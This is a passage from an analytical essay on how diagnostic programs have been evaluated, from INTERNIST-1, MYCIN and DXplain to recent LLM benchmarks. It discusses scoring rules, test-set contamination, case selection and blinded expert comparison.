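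|---|---|---|
| Definitive diagnoses only, 19 accepted cases | 17 of 43 | 40% |
| Definitive and tentative, 19 accepted cases | 25 of 43 | 58% |
| All 42 cases, if each rejected case lacked one profile and the program did as well as before on the rest | about 42 of 95 | 44% |
| All 42 cases, if the program found nothing in the rejected ones | 25 of about 95 | 26% |

The doctors' scores would probably have changed little, since the rejected diagnoses were no harder. The program would therefore have trailed the doctors by at least 20 points, rather than by 7 (58% against 65%).

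The rule also favoured patients with few diagnoses, since the program was more likely to cover all their diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 worked on one problem at a time and was weakest when several diseases interacted, so 44% may still overstate its performance.

Project members had also read the final diagnoses before anyone entered the findings, which could have biased the test. Translating a printed case into a fixed vocabulary takes judgment, and someone who knows the answer may be more careful to enter the findings that point to it. It would have been safer to have someone who had not seen the diagnoses enter the findings.

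### A century of cases for LLMs

Nobody can list the diseases an LLM covers, so its testers cannot exclude cases the way Miller and colleagues did, and instead give it all of them. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected all 7,102 CPCs published from October 1923 to February 2025 and built CPC-Bench, a set of 47,648 questions in ten tasks. However, no task uses a case from before 1980, and the tasks that ask for a diagnosis from the case description use only 377 cases, all from 2015 onwards.

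For the main diagnostic task, a model reads everything printed before the discussant's remarks and returns a ranked list of ten diagnoses. A second LLM then checks whether the case's final diagnosis is on the list, and at what rank. The 1982 evaluation of INTERNIST-1 would have given credit only for first place. There has plainly been a great deal of progress since then, but this difference in scoring alone makes it unsafe to measure that progress by comparing a modern percentage with INTERNIST-1's 58%.

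Across all the text-only tasks, OpenAI's o3 answered 76% of questions correctly. The team's system, CaBot, which gives o3 a tool for searching medical abstracts, answered 81% correctly. These averages combine diagnosis with quite different skills, such as finding the right citation for a claim.

Another task is more informative about diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues divided each case into successive events in the patient's illness, about eight on average, and asked for a new list of possible diagnoses after each of the first few. After the first event, o3 had the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth event, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15. The models were almost equal at the start, but o3 made much better use of the later information. Doctors had gathered that information by deciding what to ask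 and which tests to order, so a model that reads the finished case benefits from their decisions.

### Making the program ask for the facts

To address this problem, Microsoft researchers turned 304 CPCs from 2017 to 2025 into a kind of interview, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The program, or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another LLM marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more, which means that treatment would be largely unchanged, counts as correct. The researchers also added up the price of every test ordered.

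The published cases did not include answers to every question. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available" when information was missing, but this showed the player which lines of inquiry the real doctors had not followed. So the researchers had the gatekeeper invent results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

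The invented results may still make the cases easier. In the one consultation that Nori and colleagues print at length, Microsoft's system put Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder, at the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays to test for it. The gatekeeper, which had the final diagnosis in its files, invented results for both tests that showed the classic pattern of the disease, though real biopsies are often less clear.

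Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one LLM play five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. Running on o3, the system diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396 in tests and visits, or 85.5% at $7,184. By itself, o3 scored 78.6% at $7,850. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying model, and the panel mainly saved money.

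Twenty-one physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. This comparison made headlines, but the test conditions matter. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, LLMs or any other outside source, partly because they could have found the answers by searching. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to finish as many cases as they could, and the physicians spent about 12 minutes on each. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult.

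On the 1969 cases, the hospital's clinicians had scored 65% and the discussants 81%. The cases, information and scoring all differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but doctors were almost certainly not four times better in 1969. The discussants were experts who spoke with the whole case in front of them, and the clinicians had looked after the patients. How well a program does against doctors on a CPC depends heavily on which doctors take part and what they are allowed to do.

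Microsoft has since tested part of this in a later version of the study, which appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and used newer models from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. An article in the Korean press, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), reports that doctors without references got 22% of the complex cases right, those with textbooks and internet searches got 36%, and doctors scored 47% on the emergency cases.

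The ban on references had made the doctors look worse, but lifting it closed only a small part of the gap. The gap was narrower on the emergency cases, which came from a database of US emergency visits and represented common complaints, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report. MAI-DxO still led the doctors by a large margin on these cases, 33 points, compared with 47 on the complex cases when the doctors could look things up. Specialists and hospital teams, who would normally handle the complex cases, again took no part.

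### Early lists and final answers

Most of these scores depend on the final diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (April 2026) separately scored the differential diagnosis, the early list of possibilities. They gave 21 LLMs 29 standard teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, with questions on the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis, the treatment and miscellaneous topics. Models that failed one step still received the new information and continued to the next. Each model went through every case three times, and medical students marked the answers.

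Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's announcement of the study, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too early, and that nobody should yet rely on them to advise patients without supervision.

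The 80% failure rate reflects strict scoring. The questions asked the model to select all the correct options from a list, and an answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, its chance of judging all eight correctly is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so it fails 83% of the time. An answer that misses one unlikely disease counts as a failure, as does one that names nothing sensible. When Rao and colleagues analysed accuracy on individual questions, they found it was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis, which is a real but much less alarming weakness.

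The scoring also cannot show that models settle on an answer too early, because a list that is too long fails in the same way as one that is too short. No doctors took the test, so we do not know how many would have ticked exactly the right boxes. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back some of the models.

Rao and colleagues scored each model by plotting its accuracy on the five kinds of question on a five-sided chart and measuring the area inside the line. They argue that this rewards balance and separates models better than average accuracy does, since the averages ran from 81% to 90% and the area scores from 64% to 78%. But area grows with the square of length, so a model with 90% on all five would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and one with 81% on all five would score 66%. Squaring therefore accounts for most of the wider spread, and the two measures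 rank the models almost identically.

A study of real patients, published the same month, had a contrasting result for early diagnosis. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, an LLM gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first triage assessment in 67% of 76 emergency cases, compared with 50% to 55% for attending physicians. Its lead was largest when there was least information. The two findings are compatible because a list of diagnoses can contain the right disease, which is what counted in the emergency study, and still differ from the answer key of a teaching case.

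### Has the model already read the case?

All these cases were published in print or online before LLMs were tested on them, so contamination is a constant risk. A model may recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score is then poor evidence of how it will do on the next patient. One of the SDBench cases opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, respiratory failure and a hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) of 56.9%. Those details would be enough for a model trained on the article to identify it.

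Some tests make recall even easier. In *AI Consilium* (2026), several LLMs played specialists giving a joint second opinion on NEJM cases. The study gave them the article's title and permanent identifier at the start. According to its own limitations section, the results cannot show whether the models remembered the cases or reasoned through them.

The usual check compares a case's publication date with the model's cutoff, the month in which its training text ends. Developers normally state the cutoff, and a case published after it should be new to the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a careful version of this check. For each NEJM case, the researchers had a model answer 20 times and recorded how often the right diagnosis appeared in its list. They averaged this figure separately for cases from before and after the cutoff. Then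 they used a permutation test, which shuffles the "before" and "after" labels among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real one. They repeated this for 17 versions of the models, so they also corrected for the false alarms that so many tests would produce.

Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on older and newer CPCs. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest of their 304 cases hidden until they had finished designing MAI-DxO, and it did about as well on them as on the other 248. These results are good reasons to doubt that the models simply recited the answers, but they are weaker evidence against a modest boost from memory. If a system's true accuracy is about 80%, chance can shift the measured difference between 248 old cases and 56 new ones by roughly 12 percentage points either way, so a memory effect of five or ten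 points could go unnoticed.

The comparison also works only if old and new cases are equally hard. In the Microsoft study, AI systems tended to do slightly better on the newest cases. If those cases were easier, that could have hidden an advantage from memory on the older ones. Some of the 56 cases may also not have been new, since Nori and colleagues say only that most of them appeared after the models' cutoffs. They ran MAI-DxO on only one case on the day NEJM published it, when it was least likely to be in the models' training data.

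Rao and colleagues could not rule out contamination either, because their teaching cases are freely available. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the general practitioner Susana Manso García raised the same concern, but noted that the models had no access to tools or databases, which could have made them seem less capable than they are. If the models had seen the cases, that would make their weak results on early diagnosis harder to excuse and their strong final diagnoses less impressive.

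Finding new test cases was easier for the builders of INTERNIST-1 than it is for people testing LLMs. The builders knew which cases they had given the program, so they could test it on a 12-year-old volume of the journal. The doctors who wrote the disease profiles may well have read the 1969 cases as working physicians, and could have remembered something from them. But those memories could have affected the program only by slightly changing a number in a disease profile. INTERNIST-1 had nowhere to store the fact that the patient in case 17 had liver failure. An LLM can store something close to the article itself, and outsiders usually cannot inspect its training text to check whether the article was included.

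This makes 1969 one of the worst years to pick for testing an LLM. Only the newest cases are safe, and not for long. The 56 cases that Microsoft held out were recent for the models of early 2025, but developers may have trained the models of 2026 on them. A test set built from published cases has to be replaced every time a new model arrives, whereas Miller and colleagues could have used cases from 1970 at any time.

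### Hard, complete and tidy

Even new CPCs don't represent medicine as a whole, because editors pick cases that will teach their readers something, which means rare diseases or unusual forms of common ones. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* used a set of NEJM cases in which only one (1.6%) was in emergency medicine.

A program that solves the hardest cases may do no better on ordinary ones. MAI-DxO scored no higher on common emergency cases than on CPCs, while the doctors did much better on the emergency cases. Doctors are trained and practised on ordinary patients, so a comparison on rare diseases leaves out most of what they are good at. Some evidence does suggest that programs do better on easier cases. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, gave an LLM from 2024 twenty multiple-choice case challenges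 from NEJM. It got about half right, and did better on those that more of the journal's readers had solved.

CPCs also leave out patients who have nothing seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their set contains no healthy people or harmless conditions, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO gives a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about breathlessness and swollen legs, and two of them have a particular rare disease. If a program correctly diagnoses the disease in both but also diagnoses it in 3% of the others, it will give about 30 false alarms, each of which may lead to a scan or a biopsy. A set of CPCs might include the two patients with the disease, but would include none of the 30 people wrongly diagnosed, so the program would score 100%.

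A published case is complete, which a patient's record seldom is. Someone has taken a full history, removed the irrelevant notes and put events in order. Even the normal findings are clues, because a doctor thought to look for them. When Buckley and colleagues deleted normal findings from the case descriptions, the share of cases in which the models ranked the right disease first fell by only two or three points. These clues seem to help less than one would expect, but the selection and ordering of information may still make published cases easier. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an experiment by Hager and colleagues with 2,400 real patient cases, in which earlier LLMs had trouble interpreting laboratory results and following guidelines, and were sensitive to the amount and order of information.

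SDBench makes the cases somewhat less tidy by requiring the program to request each fact. But the gatekeeper that supplies the facts always answers at once, in clinical language, and never forgets or misunderstands. No one in the simulation is like the husband who leaves out his wife's stiff neck. The benchmark's measure of cost includes only money, not the wait for a result or the pain and risk of a procedure.

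Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Miller and colleagues called for this kind of study in 1982, after getting a much weaker result.

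## Tests on new cases that no system had seen

If a case has been published, a model may have been trained on the answer. Some testers avoid this by writing cases from patients' records and never publishing them. Researchers used two such collections, one of 105 cases and one of 36, to test expert systems in the 1990s, and others have since used both to test LLMs.

### Four programs and 105 patients

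In 1994, Berner and colleagues compared four diagnostic programs that doctors could then buy (DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel). Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered the cases into each program using the vocabulary its developer supplied, and the experts drew up their own list of reasonable diagnoses for each case.

Berner and colleagues used several measures because a program could do well in one way and badly in another. The simplest was whether the correct diagnosis appeared on the program's list. Relevance was the average share of a program's suggestions that experts considered reasonable, as explained in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a later proposal for a better kind of diagnostic program. Comprehensiveness was the share of the experts' own list that the program also named, as defined in *The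 Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review of such programs by Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016). The last measure counted additional diagnoses, meaning reasonable suggestions that the experts had not thought of.

For the 61-year-old woman with a fever, a headache and a stiff neck, experts might list five possibilities before anyone has drawn spinal fluid: bacterial meningitis, viral meningitis, inflammation of the brain itself, a brain abscess and a bleed around the brain. A program might list ten. Two of them, bacterial meningitis and the bleed, are also on the experts' list. A third is a clot in a vein that drains the brain, which the experts had overlooked but accept as reasonable. They reject the other seven, including tetanus. The patient turns out to have bacterial meningitis.

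| Measure | Result for this list |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed | Yes |
| Relevance | 3 of 10, or 0.3 |
| Comprehensiveness | 2 of 5, or 0.4 |
| Additional diagnoses | 1 |

If the program adds ten more suggestions and only one of them, inflammation of the brain, is worth considering, comprehensiveness rises to 3 of 5, or 0.6, while relevance falls to 4 of 20, or 0.2. A program can nearly always improve its chance of naming the right disease by naming more diseases, but its relevance falls if too few of the added diseases are worth considering.

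Across the 105 cases, the four programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71%. Their average relevance ranged from 0.19 to 0.37, and on average each named fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. Riches and colleagues, who give figures for 63 of the cases, put comprehensiveness at 39% for Meditel, 38% for DXplain, 30% for QMR and 27% for Iliad. No program was best on every measure, but each added about two diagnoses per case that the experts found relevant and had not considered. This is impressive because the experts had written the cases.

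Those two ideas came with many useless ones. In other studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed, Meditel and QMR produced lists of 40 to 50 diagnoses. A doctor given a 40-entry list with a relevance of 0.2 has to dismiss 32 suggestions to find the eight worth considering. Reading only the top of the list doesn't solve the problem. When Berner and colleagues counted just the first five or ten entries, the programs had the correct diagnosis in roughly 35% to 45% of cases, and relevance was still only about 0.25 to 0.35.

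The 52% to 71% range covers all the cases, including any whose disease was missing from a program's knowledge base. Miller and colleagues had left such cases out of their INTERNIST-1 trial. Including them means the figures combine two faults that need different repairs. A program may lack the disease, or it may have a good profile of the disease but rank it 60th.

Jerome Kassirer, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C in an editorial published with the study. A higher grade would be hard to justify, since even the most successful program missed the diagnosis in more than a quarter of the cases. Berner and colleagues advised that the programs be used by physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. This advice is sensible but awkward, because physicians who can tell at a glance which suggestions matter probably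 need them least.

### How much the choice of cases matters

DXplain's record in other studies is similar. Riches and colleagues pooled earlier tests of the program, each with 20 to 103 cases, and found that it listed the correct diagnosis 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 79%). Their review covered 11 programs, and they judged that many of the studies had a high risk of bias, particularly in how researchers had picked the cases.

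*An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* shows how much the mix of test cases can affect a ranking. Its researchers compared DXplain with their own prototype, Doknosis, on 117 cases, counting a success when the correct diagnosis was in the top 20. Doknosis came out slightly ahead, with 65% to DXplain's 62%. But 50 of the cases were infectious and tropical diseases, where Doknosis scored 92% and DXplain 76%. On the other 67, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and an exam question bank, DXplain led by about 51% to 45%. With few enough infectious and tropical cases, DXplain would have come out ahead overall.

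It helps if the people who choose the cases have no stake in any of the programs. The second unpublished collection comes close to this for LLMs, because Friedman and colleagues assembled its 36 cases from three academic medical centres for a 1999 study of Iliad and QMR. A test, a follow-up or an autopsy had settled each diagnosis, and the case writers removed anything that would have revealed it.

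### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

Friedman's group had given the 36 cases to the DXplain team at Massachusetts General Hospital more than 20 years earlier, but the team had never used them to build or adjust the program. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues ran the cases through DXplain and the March 2024 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4) and Gemini (1.5). By then DXplain had more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings. They asked each LLM to act as the discussant at a hospital conference and rank at least 25 diagnoses. Halfway through, Gemini replied that it was only a large language model and could not respond, so they reworded its instructions.

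DXplain received two kinds of input: every clinical finding in the case, or only those that doctors thought relevant to the diagnosis. The LLMs received the text of the case. The study tested DXplain and the LLMs both with and without laboratory results.

| | In top 25, no laboratory results | In top 25, with laboratory results | In top 5, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 14 (39%) |
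| DXplain, relevant findings | 18 (50%) | 23 (64%) | 14 (39%) |
| ChatGPT | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |

Mass General Brigham announced the results under a headline saying that traditional systems "outperform" generative AI, but acknowledged in the text that the results were not statistically significant. With laboratory results, DXplain led ChatGPT by three cases. That lead disappears if DXplain gets only the relevant findings, which is how doctors use it now, according to Feldman and colleagues. Without laboratory results, DXplain led ChatGPT by five cases and Gemini by six. This lead is harder to dismiss, but chance could explain it too.

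The cases on which the programs disagreed are also weak evidence that DXplain is better. Feldman and colleagues counted a program as successful if it listed the correct diagnosis in any version of the case. By this count, DXplain found seven diagnoses that ChatGPT missed, and ChatGPT found four that DXplain missed. If the programs were equally good, they would split 11 such cases at least this unevenly about 55% of the time. DXplain also had more chances to succeed, because it was tested on four versions of each case and ChatGPT on only two.

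Coverage also helped DXplain, because its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses. If four had been missing and DXplain had listed the same share of the other 32, it would have listed about 23, the same number as ChatGPT.

DXplain's developers ran the study, but they took some care not to favour their own program. The doctors who picked out the findings were not on the DXplain team, and nobody preparing the cases knew the diagnoses. Feldman and colleagues decided whether an answer matched by using a list of acceptable synonyms from the people who had written the cases. Their published conclusion, that more than one kind of program can help, was also milder than the headline result.

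Most of DXplain's nine failures could be explained by looking inside the program. Its profile of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, lacked one of the proteins the patient had. Its profile of a torn aorta counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis in another patient. Some failures were less the program's fault. One patient had a bleed around the brain, but the scan report in the case description was negative for bleeding. The developers can correct the two profiles, but those cases will then no longer be a fair test of DXplain.

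An LLM listed the right diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so the three programs together found 33 of the 36. Feldman and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of program. But three lists of 25 would give a doctor up to 75 suggestions to read, and unlike the 1994 comparison, the study didn't measure how many of them were reasonable. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of a Google model called AMIE, still used such measures. It scored doctors' lists for appropriateness and for whether they included every reasonable candidate.

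### The same 36 cases, two months earlier

Rutledge's *Diagnostic accuracy of GPT-4 on common clinical scenarios and challenging cases* (January 2024) reported a test of ChatGPT, also with GPT-4, on the same collection of 36 cases. ChatGPT included the correct diagnosis among its first six in 22 cases, or 61%. In the 1999 study, faculty physicians did so in 49% of cases and doctors in training in 44%.

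Feldman and colleagues consider this close to their own result, since ChatGPT listed the diagnosis in 23 of their cases. But they counted the top 25 diagnoses, and Rutledge counted only the top six. In their study, ChatGPT had the diagnosis in its top five in only 13 cases and in its top ten in at most 18, compared with 22 in its top six in Rutledge's test. The limit of 18 follows from their points system. They gave 5 points for a rank from 1 to 5, 4 points for 6 to 10, and so on down to 1 point for 21 to 25, and ChatGPT scored 91 in total. The 13 cases in the top five account for 65 points, which leaves 26 for the other ten cases. Each of those ten earned at least 1 point, so at most five can have earned 4 points.

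The prompts may explain much of the difference. Rutledge asked for the most likely diagnosis and all other likely ones, while Feldman and colleagues asked for at least 25. A model that has to fill a long list may order it differently. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 between January and March, or Rutledge, who works for the online health company HealthTap, may have accepted looser matches. The gap between the two tests of ChatGPT is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and DXplain. By the same arithmetic, DXplain can have placed no more than 21 of the diagnoses in its top ten, so Rutledge's version of ChatGPT would have ranked them better than DXplain did.

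Rutledge notes that two of the cases had appeared as examples in a supplement to a journal article. Feldman and colleagues had believed the cases were secret, and had found none of them by searching the internet and questioning the LLMs. Two cases can shift a score by at most six percentage points, and any help from them would have gone to the LLMs, so they can't explain DXplain's lead. The other cases become harder to keep secret with use, because anyone who tests a commercial LLM has to send it the cases and rely on the company not to train on them.

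### Six of the 105 cases, for doctors and LLMs

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are now several generations old, so the 2025 study is poor evidence about how DXplain compares with the models doctors use today. Two other tests on unpublished cases, one with a newer model, compared LLMs with doctors but did not include DXplain.

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) chose six of the 105 cases in the 1994 collection, which nobody had released. They left out very simple cases and extremely rare diseases, updated the laboratory results, and replaced some telltale terms with descriptions. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis" to a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. GPT-4 on its own had a median score of 92% per case, compared with 74% for doctors using their usual references. For *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the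 reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) later gave the six cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 97%.

These numbers measure something different from the 52% to 71% of 1994, so they don't show that computers have nearly solved the collection. Goh and colleagues gave points for three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. The final diagnosis was worth only two points, so a program could get it wrong and still score about 90%.

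Six cases are also too few to rank good models. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that o1-preview scored 4 points higher than GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 19 points lower to 28 points higher. They estimated its lead over the doctors at 20 points, but even the confidence interval for that lead just included zero. Goh and colleagues chose six cases because doctors could finish no more than that in an hour. Models don't have this limit, and running o1-preview on all 105 cases with the original measures would have given better evidence of how much programs have improved since 1994.

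### Who picks out the findings

All these scores depend partly on the person who prepares the case for the program. If the program has a fixed vocabulary, this person has to decide which facts matter and then find the program's term for each. In the studies that Riches and colleagues reviewed, preparing a case took about 22 minutes with Meditel, 30 with DXplain and up to four hours with QMR. With Isabel, a newer web-based program, the average ranged from less than a minute in one study to six minutes in another.

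Feldman and colleagues measured how much doctors differ at the first step. Three hospital physicians read each case and marked every clinical finding, then marked those relevant to the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three agreed on 91% of the clinical findings. But of the findings that at least one physician thought relevant, all three picked only 20%, two picked 30%, and one picked the other 50%.

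The researchers entered only findings that at least two of the three physicians had marked. Two members of the DXplain team then translated these into its vocabulary. They didn't know the diagnoses, but they knew the program better than almost any doctor would. DXplain's 64% with relevant findings therefore reflects help from three physicians and two expert users. A doctor working alone would enter a different list, perhaps one missing something important. Feldman and colleagues could have measured the user's contribution directly by running each physician's selection separately and comparing the three scores.

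DXplain listed more diagnoses when it was given all the findings than when it was given only the relevant ones. The difference was three diagnoses with laboratory results included and two without them. Doctors apparently left out facts that the program could use. More experienced doctors may leave out more, since one study in the review found that less experienced users entered more data. However, *Cracking the code* compared Isabel with case conferences on patients who might have rare diseases, and concluded that Isabel helped when clinicians filtered the input and might not be fully effective on its own. Whether filtering helps probably depends on how well a program handles irrelevant facts.

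With free text, users don't have to search for the right term, and Feldman and colleagues report early work in which an LLM reads a case and enters the findings into DXplain. But someone still has to write the text and decide what to include. When an LLM is given an expert's summary, its score partly reflects the writer's skill, just as DXplain's score partly reflects the operator's.

*Use of GPT-4 to Analyze Medical Records of Patients With Extensive Investigations* examined which words GPT-4 depended on in the records of six older patients. GPT-4's first choice was correct for four of them, while the clinicians were right about two and Isabel about none. But for most of the patients, GPT-4 needed a particular phrase in the record to respond appropriately. One was "proximal stiffness", or stiffness near the trunk, as in the shoulders and hips. A patient would be more likely to say that it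 hurts to get out of a chair, and somebody with medical training has to turn that complaint into the phrase. The pattern is plausible, but six patients are too few to show how often it occurs.

The user also has to write the request, and the two tests of ChatGPT on the 36 cases suggest that the wording can matter as much as the choice of program. Goh and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4 over several drafts, which they say may be one reason it scored higher alone than doctors did when using it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* includes a similar warning about its own trial. Staff made sure that the students entered all the case information and gave them a standard prompt, but didn't record how often the first attempt was incomplete or wrong. That number would have been useful to anyone planning to let students use a chatbot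 unsupervised.

One way to reduce the case writer's influence is to use the hospital record as it stands. Brodeur and colleagues did this with 79 randomly selected emergency patients in Boston, apparently in an earlier version of the emergency study described above. They gave OpenAI's o1 the unedited information available at three moments, and compared its diagnoses with those of two attending physicians:

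| Correct or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 80% | 76% | 68% |

So o1 did well without a tidy summary, which is stronger evidence that it is useful to doctors than a high score on six edited cases. It still benefited from what the staff found and wrote down. Its score rose 14 points between triage and admission, while the physicians' scores rose 20 and 22 points with the same notes. Even the sparse triage record contained a trained person's observations, and a nurse who noticed the stiff neck would have written it there.

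## Blinded comparison with human experts

Treatment questions rarely have a single right answer, so the MYCIN team asked experts whether they approved of the program's recommendations. The team needed three studies to get a score it could interpret.

### Two approval ratings of 75%

Shortliffe ran the first study for his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division judged MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia. Each expert ran one case at a terminal to see how the program behaved, then read printouts of the other 14. Shortliffe put questions in the printouts so the experts would judge each step separately, including whether the patient needed treatment, which bacteria were likely and which drugs to give.

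*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%. The team had wanted at least 90% before anyone used it on patients, so they were disappointed. But they did not know whether 90% was achievable, because nobody had scored a doctor's advice in the same way.

The experts also complained that they could not get a feel for a patient by reading MYCIN's questions, and wondered how the program could. Critics pointed out that the judges worked at Stanford, where the team had built MYCIN. Prescribing habits and drug resistance differ between regions, so experts elsewhere might not approve of the same advice.

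For another bacteremia study in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten experts, five of them from other centres, and paid them a small fee. It sent them copies of 15 patients' charts instead of printouts. Some took more than a year to return their forms. By then the team had refined MYCIN's bacteremia rules considerably, but approval was again about 75%.

The lack of improvement suggested that something besides the program was keeping the score down. The judges still knew they were rating a computer. One objected that the program had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and that you would have to see such a patient to judge, though this judge had not seen the patient either. The team also began to wonder whether experts disagreed with one another so much that nobody could score much above 75%.

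### Ten prescribers and eight judges

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the study that dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case, and one to three viral cases. The team summarized everything each patient's doctors had known before starting treatment, then ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program.

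Eight people at Stanford with no connection to the project prescribed from the same summaries: five infectious disease faculty members, a fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. They could use any textbook and take as long as they liked, unlike the physicians in Microsoft's first study. Including MYCIN's advice and the treatment the county hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

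Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then received the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format. Nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a program. They wrote down their own treatment for each patient, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

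| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
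| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN won majority approval in 70% of the cases, no better than before. That score had disappointed the team, but it now looked good next to the five faculty members' average of 44% on the same measure.

Including a student was an easy way to test the ratings. The student came last and missed the most infections, which suggests the judges were responding to the quality of the prescriptions. If the student had scored as well as the faculty, MYCIN's 65% would have been very weak evidence that it prescribed well.

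### What a lead of two ratings is worth

Yu and colleagues wrote that MYCIN received a higher rating than any of the human prescribers. It did receive the most "acceptable" ratings, but only 2 more, out of 80, than the best faculty member. On majority approval, it tied with the treatment the county hospital actually gave.

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings and found that 37 of the 800 were inconsistent. In 15 of these, a judge had rejected a treatment identical to their own. In the other 22, a judge had given different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. The inconsistent ratings averaged almost four per prescriber, about twice MYCIN's lead. Some judges had apparently reacted to the doses, although the team had asked them to consider only the choice of drugs.

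The small number of patients further weakens the lead, because one different prescription could have changed MYCIN's total by as many as eight ratings. In one of the three cases where MYCIN lacked a majority, the judges split evenly. MYCIN and four judges chose penicillin for a patient with meningococcal meningitis, a common bacterial form, but the other four wanted a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism.

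The judges also agreed with each other surprisingly little. Letsinger compared every possible pair of judges and found that the two gave the same verdict on a prescription, acceptable or not, 59.1% of the time on average. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. Two judges who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree 50.2% of the time, both accepting 28.6% of prescriptions and both rejecting 21.6%.

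Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

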